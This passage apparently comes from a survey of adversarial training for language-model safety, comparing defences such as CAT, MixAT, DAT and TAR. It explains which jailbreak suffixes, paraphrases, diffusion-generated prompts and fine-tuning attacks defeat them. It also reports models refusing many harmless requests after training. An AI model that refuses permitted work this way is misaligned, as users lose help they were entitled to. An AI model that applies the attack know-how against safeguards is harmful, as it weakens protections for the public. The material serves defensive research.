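which makes the harmful response less likely and the refusal more likely. A further term preserves the model's answers to ordinary requests. The inner maximisation looks for the x̂ that makes y_h most likely.

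Searching for adversarial inputs is much harder for text than for images. A model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, with no valid inputs between them for a small gradient step to reach. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about 10⁹⁰ possible strings of 20 tokens. GCG, the best-known search of this kind, gradually improves a string of tokens added to the end of a request. R2D2, a method that trains a model on such suffixes, takes over 100 GPU-hours for a model with 7 billion parameters.

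A language model first turns each token into a vector of numbers, called an embedding, and gradient steps work well on embeddings. Continuous adversarial training (CAT), which Xhonneux and colleagues introduced in 2024, runs a search like PGD on the embeddings of a harmful request. Latent adversarial training (LAT) does the same to the activations of the model's hidden layers. Dékány and colleagues estimate that training Zephyr-7B costs $20 with CAT, compared with $192 with R2D2.

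The perturbations found by searching a ball around a request's embeddings match real attacks poorly. Most perturbed embeddings do not correspond to any token, so an attacker could not type them. The ball also contains only sequences with the same number of tokens as the request, so it excludes added suffixes and longer paraphrases at any radius. Training on these perturbations protects against those attacks only if the resulting robustness transfers to them.

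The table gives the success rates of several attacks on Zephyr-7B after different kinds of training. There were 40 harmful requests, so each accounts for 2.5 percentage points. The last column gives the share of 250 harmless but suspicious-sounding requests that the model answered.

| Training perturbations | Paraphrases | Rewriting by another model | Suffixes | At least one attack | Harmless requests answered |
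|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.5% | 97.5% | 85.0% | 100.0% | 98.8% |
| Suffixes (R2D2) | 65.0% | 7.5% | 0.0% | 77.5% | 33.6% |
| Embeddings (CAT) | 25.0% | 55.0% | 12.5% | 67.5% | 50.0% |
| Paraphrases | 2.5% | 15.0% | 55.0% | 77.5% | 94.0% |
| Paraphrases and embeddings, separately | 2.5% | 15.0% | 10.0% | 22.5% | 47.2% |
| Embeddings around paraphrases (MixAT) | 0.0% | 0.0% | 12.5% | 15.0% | 74.0% |
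| MixAT with some suffixes | 0.0% | 5.0% | 2.5% | 7.5% | 56.4% |

Training on embedding perturbations protects quite well against suffix attacks but less well against paraphrased requests. Training on suffixes stopped suffix attacks completely but left the model open to paraphrases, while training on paraphrases did nearly the reverse. Under each of the three training methods, at least one attack worked on at least two-thirds of the requests.

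### Perturbing embeddings around a paraphrase

MixAT combines two kinds of perturbation in one training example. It first picks a paraphrase x′ from the set R(x) of rewordings of the request, and then searches for a harmful embedding perturbation around the paraphrase:

$$\big\{\, e(x') + \delta \;:\; x' \in R(x),\; \lVert\delta\rVert_2 \le \varepsilon \,\big\}$$

where e(x′) is the list of embeddings. Half the batches start from paraphrases and half from plain requests. The paraphrases come from a language model that uses 40 persuasion strategies, and they add less than a dollar to the cost of a training run.

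Training on the same two kinds of perturbation separately did slightly worse than combining them, by three requests out of 40 on Zephyr-7B and five on Llama-3-8B. These differences are weak evidence for either model alone. Dékány and colleagues also found that the embeddings of the combined perturbations were the least similar to the original request and the closest overall to those of GCG suffixes, which would help explain the difference.

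Training needs to include undisguised harmful requests as well as paraphrases. The model trained only on paraphrases complied with 17.5% of the undisguised requests, compared with none for MixAT. Image networks trained only on noisy pictures have a similar problem with clean ones.

Training attacks also have to be regenerated as the model's weights change, because a fixed set goes out of date. When Dékány and colleagues generated all the training attacks once, on the original model, the share of requests on which at least one attack worked rose from 25.0% to 52.5% on Llama-3-8B.

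The training attack can still be weaker than the test attack if both are of the same kind. For the last row of the table, 10% of the training examples contained suffixes from a search one-fifth as long as the one used in testing. This cut the success rate of the full-length suffix attack on Llama-3-8B from 22.5% to 2.5%, but training took nearly eight times as long.

More seriously, the models refuse too much. After MixAT, Llama-3-8B answered only 40.0% of the harmless requests, down from 98.0%, and Qwen2.5-14B answered 40.4%, down from 99.2%. Since a model that refuses everything is perfectly robust, some of the measured robustness may come from refusing too often. The embedding perturbations seem to be mainly responsible, because all four models tested answered far more harmless requests when trained only on paraphrases.

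Repeated attempts also weaken these defences, just as repeated attempts with fresh noise weaken those of image classifiers. When Dékány and colleagues sampled ten responses to each request and made the model's word choice more random, the average rate of harmful responses hardly changed, but the chance that at least one of the ten was harmful rose.

### Distributional Adversarial Training

Hu and colleagues argue that most earlier work improved the inner search and neglected the choice of requests to search around. They compare two quantities:

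$$R_{\text{pop}} = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim q}\Big[\max_{\delta} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big], \qquad R_{\text{emp}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \max_{\delta} L(\theta, x_i+\delta, y_i)$$

The population risk R_pop averages the worst-case loss over q, the distribution of prompts and harmful responses in natural language. The empirical risk R_emp averages it over the n prompts in the training set. Even a perfect inner search lowers only R_emp, so a model can resist attacks around every training prompt and still fail on a prompt that is far from all of them. Examples include ordinary sentences that no optimiser produced, such as requests rewritten in the past tense or translated into a language with little training data.

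To cover more of q, Distributional Adversarial Training (DAT) generates new prompts that would lead to a given harmful response. An ordinary language model isn't suited to this because it writes from left to right, from prompt to response. A diffusion language model learns prompts and responses jointly, so it can fill in whichever is missing. Hu and colleagues took harmful responses from the training part of HarmBench, a standard collection of harmful requests, and had the diffusion model LLaDA write 1,000 candidate prompts for each behaviour. They kept the 16 per behaviour that worked best against the model they wanted to protect, 1,600 in all. The diffusion-generated prompts were more varied than GCG's and worked on more of the other models.

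Training then perturbs the embeddings of these prompts as CAT does:

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{y_h,\; x\sim p_{\text{diff}}(x\mid y_h)}\Big[\max_\delta\; \log\frac{p_\theta(y_h\mid x+\delta)}{p_\theta(y_s\mid x+\delta)}\Big] + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(p_{\theta_0}(\cdot\mid x)\,\Vert\, p_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big]$$

Here p_diff is the diffusion model's distribution, and the second expectation is over ordinary conversations. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the model's answers have moved from those of the original model θ₀. In practice, only the number of gradient steps limits the size of the perturbation δ.

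The next table gives attack success rates on Llama-3-8B for 100 harmful behaviours from another collection, JailbreakBench. The "Random changes" attack alters the spelling and layout of a request many times. Another attack, repeating plain requests, hardly ever worked on the trained models.

| Training | Suffixes | Rewriting by another model | Random changes | Diffusion-generated prompts | At least one attack | Harmless requests answered |
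|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 39% | 30% | 99% | 98% | 100% | 66.0% |
| CAT | 4% | 13% | 0% | 88% | 88% | 46.4% |
| LAT | 9% | 15% | 0% | 94% | 94% | 44.4% |
| MixAT with suffixes | 4% | 3% | 2% | 77% | 77% | 45.6% |
| Diffusion prompts only | 20% | 13% | 88% | 23% | 88% | 53.6% |
| DAT | 8% | 8% | 0% | 32% | 36% | 46.4% |

On Qwen2.5-14B, at least one attack succeeded for 18% of behaviours after DAT, 75% after MixAT and 93% after CAT. DAT needs both its embedding perturbations and its diffusion prompts. Without the perturbations, random changes to the text worked on 88% of behaviours, and without the diffusion prompts, attacks using diffusion prompts also worked on 88%. Llama-3-8B answers as many harmless requests after DAT as after CAT, so the extra prompts did not increase over-refusal there.

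DAT's entire advantage over earlier methods comes from its results on diffusion-generated prompts, and it was trained on prompts generated by the same method. The test behaviours came from a different collection, so DAT did learn something general about prompts of this kind. It was slightly worse than MixAT against suffix and rewriting attacks on Llama-3-8B. None of the attacks translates a request or puts it in the past tense, so the comparison doesn't test whether DAT fixes the failures that motivated it.

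The MixAT row also shows how much a worst-case figure depends on which attacks are tried. Dékány and colleagues had reported a worst-case figure of 15.0% for this kind of model, while Hu and colleagues found 77%. Hu and colleagues used different requests and a different judge, but suffixes and rewriting still rarely worked, so the rise is almost certainly due to the new attack.

Increasing the number of prompts per behaviour from one to 16 lowered the success rate of diffusion-generated prompts from 54% to 22%. This is lower than the 32% in the main table for DAT with 16 prompts, probably because the model in this second comparison refused more harmless requests.

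The quality of the prompts mattered at least as much as their number. Training on the 16 least effective of the 1,000 candidates left the model robust on 39% of behaviours, while training on a single effective prompt per behaviour gave 46% and training on the 16 best gave 78%. Prompts that are varied but not harmful are therefore a poor substitute for attacks, as random noise was for image classifiers. The total variation bound behind DAT also fits this training less well, because it covers everything the diffusion model generates, while training used only the 1.6% of prompts that worked best against one model.

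### Simulated fine-tuning as the inner loop

Anyone can download an open-weight model and fine-tune it, which means continuing its training on new data. A few fine-tuning steps on harmful examples are enough to remove ordinary refusal training. Here an attacker chooses how the weights change, whereas the chip errors discussed earlier changed them at random.

Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, treat this as a min-max problem. Their method, Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR), simulates fine-tuning attacks during training and adjusts the original weights so that the attacks fail:

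$$\min_\theta\; \lambda_{\text{TR}}\;\mathbb{E}_{a\sim A}\big[L_{\text{TR}}(a(\theta))\big] + \lambda_{\text{retain}}\,L_{\text{retain}}(\theta)$$

Here a is an attack drawn from the training set of attacks A, and a(θ) is the weights after the attack. L_TR is low if the attack has failed, and L_retain preserves the model's other abilities. The attacker's minimisation replaces the inner maximisation. TAR averages over attacks sampled from A instead of taking the worst one, so A corresponds to the set of training perturbations used for images.

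Most of the experiments concern hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and computer security. TAR first installs a safeguard that pushes the model's internal representations of hazardous text towards random vectors. Then, in each of 750 rounds, the program

1. copies the current weights and fine-tunes the copy for 64 steps, as an attacker would;
2. computes L_TR at points along the way, so that one run stands in for attacks of many lengths;
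3. applies the resulting gradients to the original weights, along with the gradient of L_retain.

The third step treats the attacker's change to the weights as a constant, as ordinary adversarial training does with δ. Danskin's theorem cannot justify this here, even approximately, because the attacker minimises a different loss from the defender's and stops after 64 steps.

The choice of L_TR was crucial. When it rewarded a high training loss for the attacker, the model learned to make that loss spike in the first few steps, after which the attacker quickly recovered. The final version rewards high entropy after an attack, which means spreading the model's predictions on hazardous text as evenly as possible over the vocabulary. This kept the attacker's loss high throughout the simulated run.

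Real attackers can take more than 64 steps. Suppose each step closes 1% of the remaining distance between the weights and the attacker's goal. After 64 steps, 53% of the original distance remains, but after 500 steps only 0.7% does, so moving the starting point further away would only delay the attacker. TAR did better than this calculation suggests in one test, where the attacker's loss stopped falling after about 200 steps and stayed high for 1,000. Longer simulated attacks in training extended this plateau but took more computation.

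Up to 26 adversaries then attacked the safeguarded versions of Llama-3-8B. The adversaries differed in their data, optimiser, learning rate, batch size and number of steps (500 by default). The table shows accuracy on multiple-choice questions about hazardous subjects, where guessing gives 25%, and on general-knowledge questions before any attack.

| Subject | No safeguard | Best earlier method, after attacks | TAR, before attacks | TAR, after attacks | General knowledge without and with TAR |
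|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 70.5% | 61.3% | 28.1% | 35.2% | 67.3%, 54.7% |
| Chemistry | 47.8% | 44.3% | 28.4% | 27.1% | 68.2%, 56.5% |
| Computer security | 46.4% | 41.3% | 23.6% | 28.6% | 68.2%, 60.7% |

The post-attack figures are averages over all the adversaries. TAR was less robust to some of them, particularly those using unusual learning rates or methods such as LoRA, which trains small added matrices instead of all the weights. Tamirisa and colleagues conclude that TAR is sensitive to which adversaries it samples in training.

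The TAR paper also tested the effect of training on a wider sample of attacks. A two-stage attack had broken earlier versions of TAR, so the paper added a 64-step version of it to the training set for biology. Accuracy after the 500-step versions of this attack fell from 58.7% to 29.7%, and the average over all 26 adversaries fell from 44.9% to 35.2%. Only two of the 26 were of the added type, so resistance to the other 24 must have improved by about 8 points on average. This is good evidence that training against one more attack can help against others, but it is a single comparison, and the test adversaries include the attack that prompted the change.

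TAR was much less effective for refusals. After fine-tuning attacks, jailbreak prompts succeeded 63.9% of the time against the TAR model, compared with 72.5% for a model with ordinary refusal training. TAR also lowered the model's conversation score from 8.1 to 6.3 out of 10.

### New seeds and small changes of set-up

Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, reran three of the original attacks on the released TAR model for biology. They used the original code and ran each attack five times, changing only the random seed. Tamirisa and colleagues had reported that two of these attacks failed completely and that the third partly worked. In the new runs, each attack's best result was above 60% accuracy, not far below that of the unprotected model. The originally reported figures all fell within the range of the five runs, which suggests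 they were real but lucky results.

Tamirisa and colleagues later identified a software error as a cause. A library had overridden the seeds they set, so the test attacks processed their data only in orders that the training attacks had already used. The test perturbations were therefore a subset of the training perturbations with respect to data order, which nobody had thought of as part of the threat model. After correcting the error, Tamirisa and colleagues found consistent protection for 500 steps and varying results by 1,000. The original claim, according to Qi and colleagues, was resistance for up to 5,000 steps.

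RepNoise, another defence, also pushes representations of harmful text towards noise. Its original tests never shuffled the attacker's data. In two of the three main settings, the worst of five runs with shuffling was about as harmful as an attack on the unprotected model.

Attacks on both defences became more consistent when Qi and colleagues replaced the original training code with a widely used library. When they also made a modest change to the training schedule, the attacks recovered most of the knowledge TAR had hidden nearly every time. They trace TAR's earlier resistance to very large gradients in the first steps of fine-tuning, which damage the weights and make the attack fail. This protection largely disappears if the attacker's training is stable from the start. The effect resembles gradient masking in image classifiers.

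Fine-tuning on harmless text supports this reading. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned the TAR model only on biology text it was supposed to remember, and it regained most of its lost accuracy on the hazardous questions. That text should not have taught it the hazardous material, so the knowledge must still have been in the weights.

Some hazardous knowledge was accessible in the first released TAR model without any fine-tuning. Accuracy on questions testing that knowledge rose above 45% when they appeared in the model's usual chat format. Tamirisa and colleagues found that hazardous text had gotten into the data meant to preserve general abilities, and the retrained model no longer has this weakness. However, Qi and colleagues report that the new version is too reluctant to answer ordinary biology questions.

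They also object to averaging over adversaries. Of the 28 adversaries in the original biology tests, 20 were variants of the same fine-tuning on the same dataset, and only two used LoRA, which largely broke the defence. If 26 attacks left accuracy at 30% and two restored it to 70%, the average would be 33%, which looks like a success, but an attacker would use one of the two. If the threat model includes a deliberate attacker, the defence should be judged by its worst result over attacks and seeds.

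### Searching for the worst attack

*TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal et al., 2026) automates the search for each attack's worst result. It tested 21 open-weight models with nine kinds of attack: seven malicious ones and two that were ordinary fine-tuning on harmless data, which can weaken refusals by accident. For each combination of model and attack, a program tried 40 settings and kept the one that made the model most harmful without lowering its general ability by more than 10%. A judge scored the responses to harmful requests from 0 to 1, with higher scores for more compliant, specific and convincing answers.

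At least one attack raised the score above 0.74 on every model. Without the limit on lost ability, the search can choose a model that complies with every request but has become incapable. One attack without this limit cut Qwen3-8B's accuracy on a general-knowledge test from 59% to 18%.

The 21 models included five versions of Llama-3-8B with published defences. TAR lowered the worst score by 0.12, more than the other defences, but its accuracy on the general-knowledge test was about 18% before any attack, compared with about 45% for the unprotected model. Hossain and colleagues attribute eight points of that loss to answers in the wrong format. Because the judge also rates quality, part of TAR's lower harmfulness score may just reflect a less capable model. Hossain and colleagues also trained TAR themselves on three models. It lowered the average score after malicious attacks from 0.85 to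 0.79 on one and had no effect on the other two. These tests measure refusals, where TAR was weak from the beginning, so they are weaker evidence of how well it protects hazardous knowledge.

One experiment isolates a mismatch in attack strength. Two defences, TAR and Booster, were tuned against a weakened fine-tuning attack with few steps and little harmful data. Tuning lowered Booster's score after the weakened attack from 0.56 to 0.07 on Qwen3-8B, and TAR's from 0.39 to 0.22 on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Under the full-strength attack, every version of both defences scored at least 0.82.

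Neither this benchmark nor the tests by Qi and colleagues varied the range of attacks in TAR's training, so the two-stage attack that Tamirisa and colleagues added remains the main evidence that training on a wider range of attacks helps against changes to the weights. TAR gives up a lot of general ability for protection that a new seed or schedule can remove. For example, giving the tamper-resistance term four times the weight lowered average accuracy on hazardous biology after attacks from 39.9% to 35.2%, but it also lowered accuracy on general knowledge from 62.5% to 54.7%.

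Even a very wide sample of fine-tuning attacks would leave out attacks that involve no fine-tuning. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* argues that someone who runs an open-weight model on their own machine can instead change its prompts or internal representations, with far fewer resources. In the tests by Hossain and colleagues, one such attack, on the embeddings, was comparatively mild for models with 7 to 8 billion parameters.
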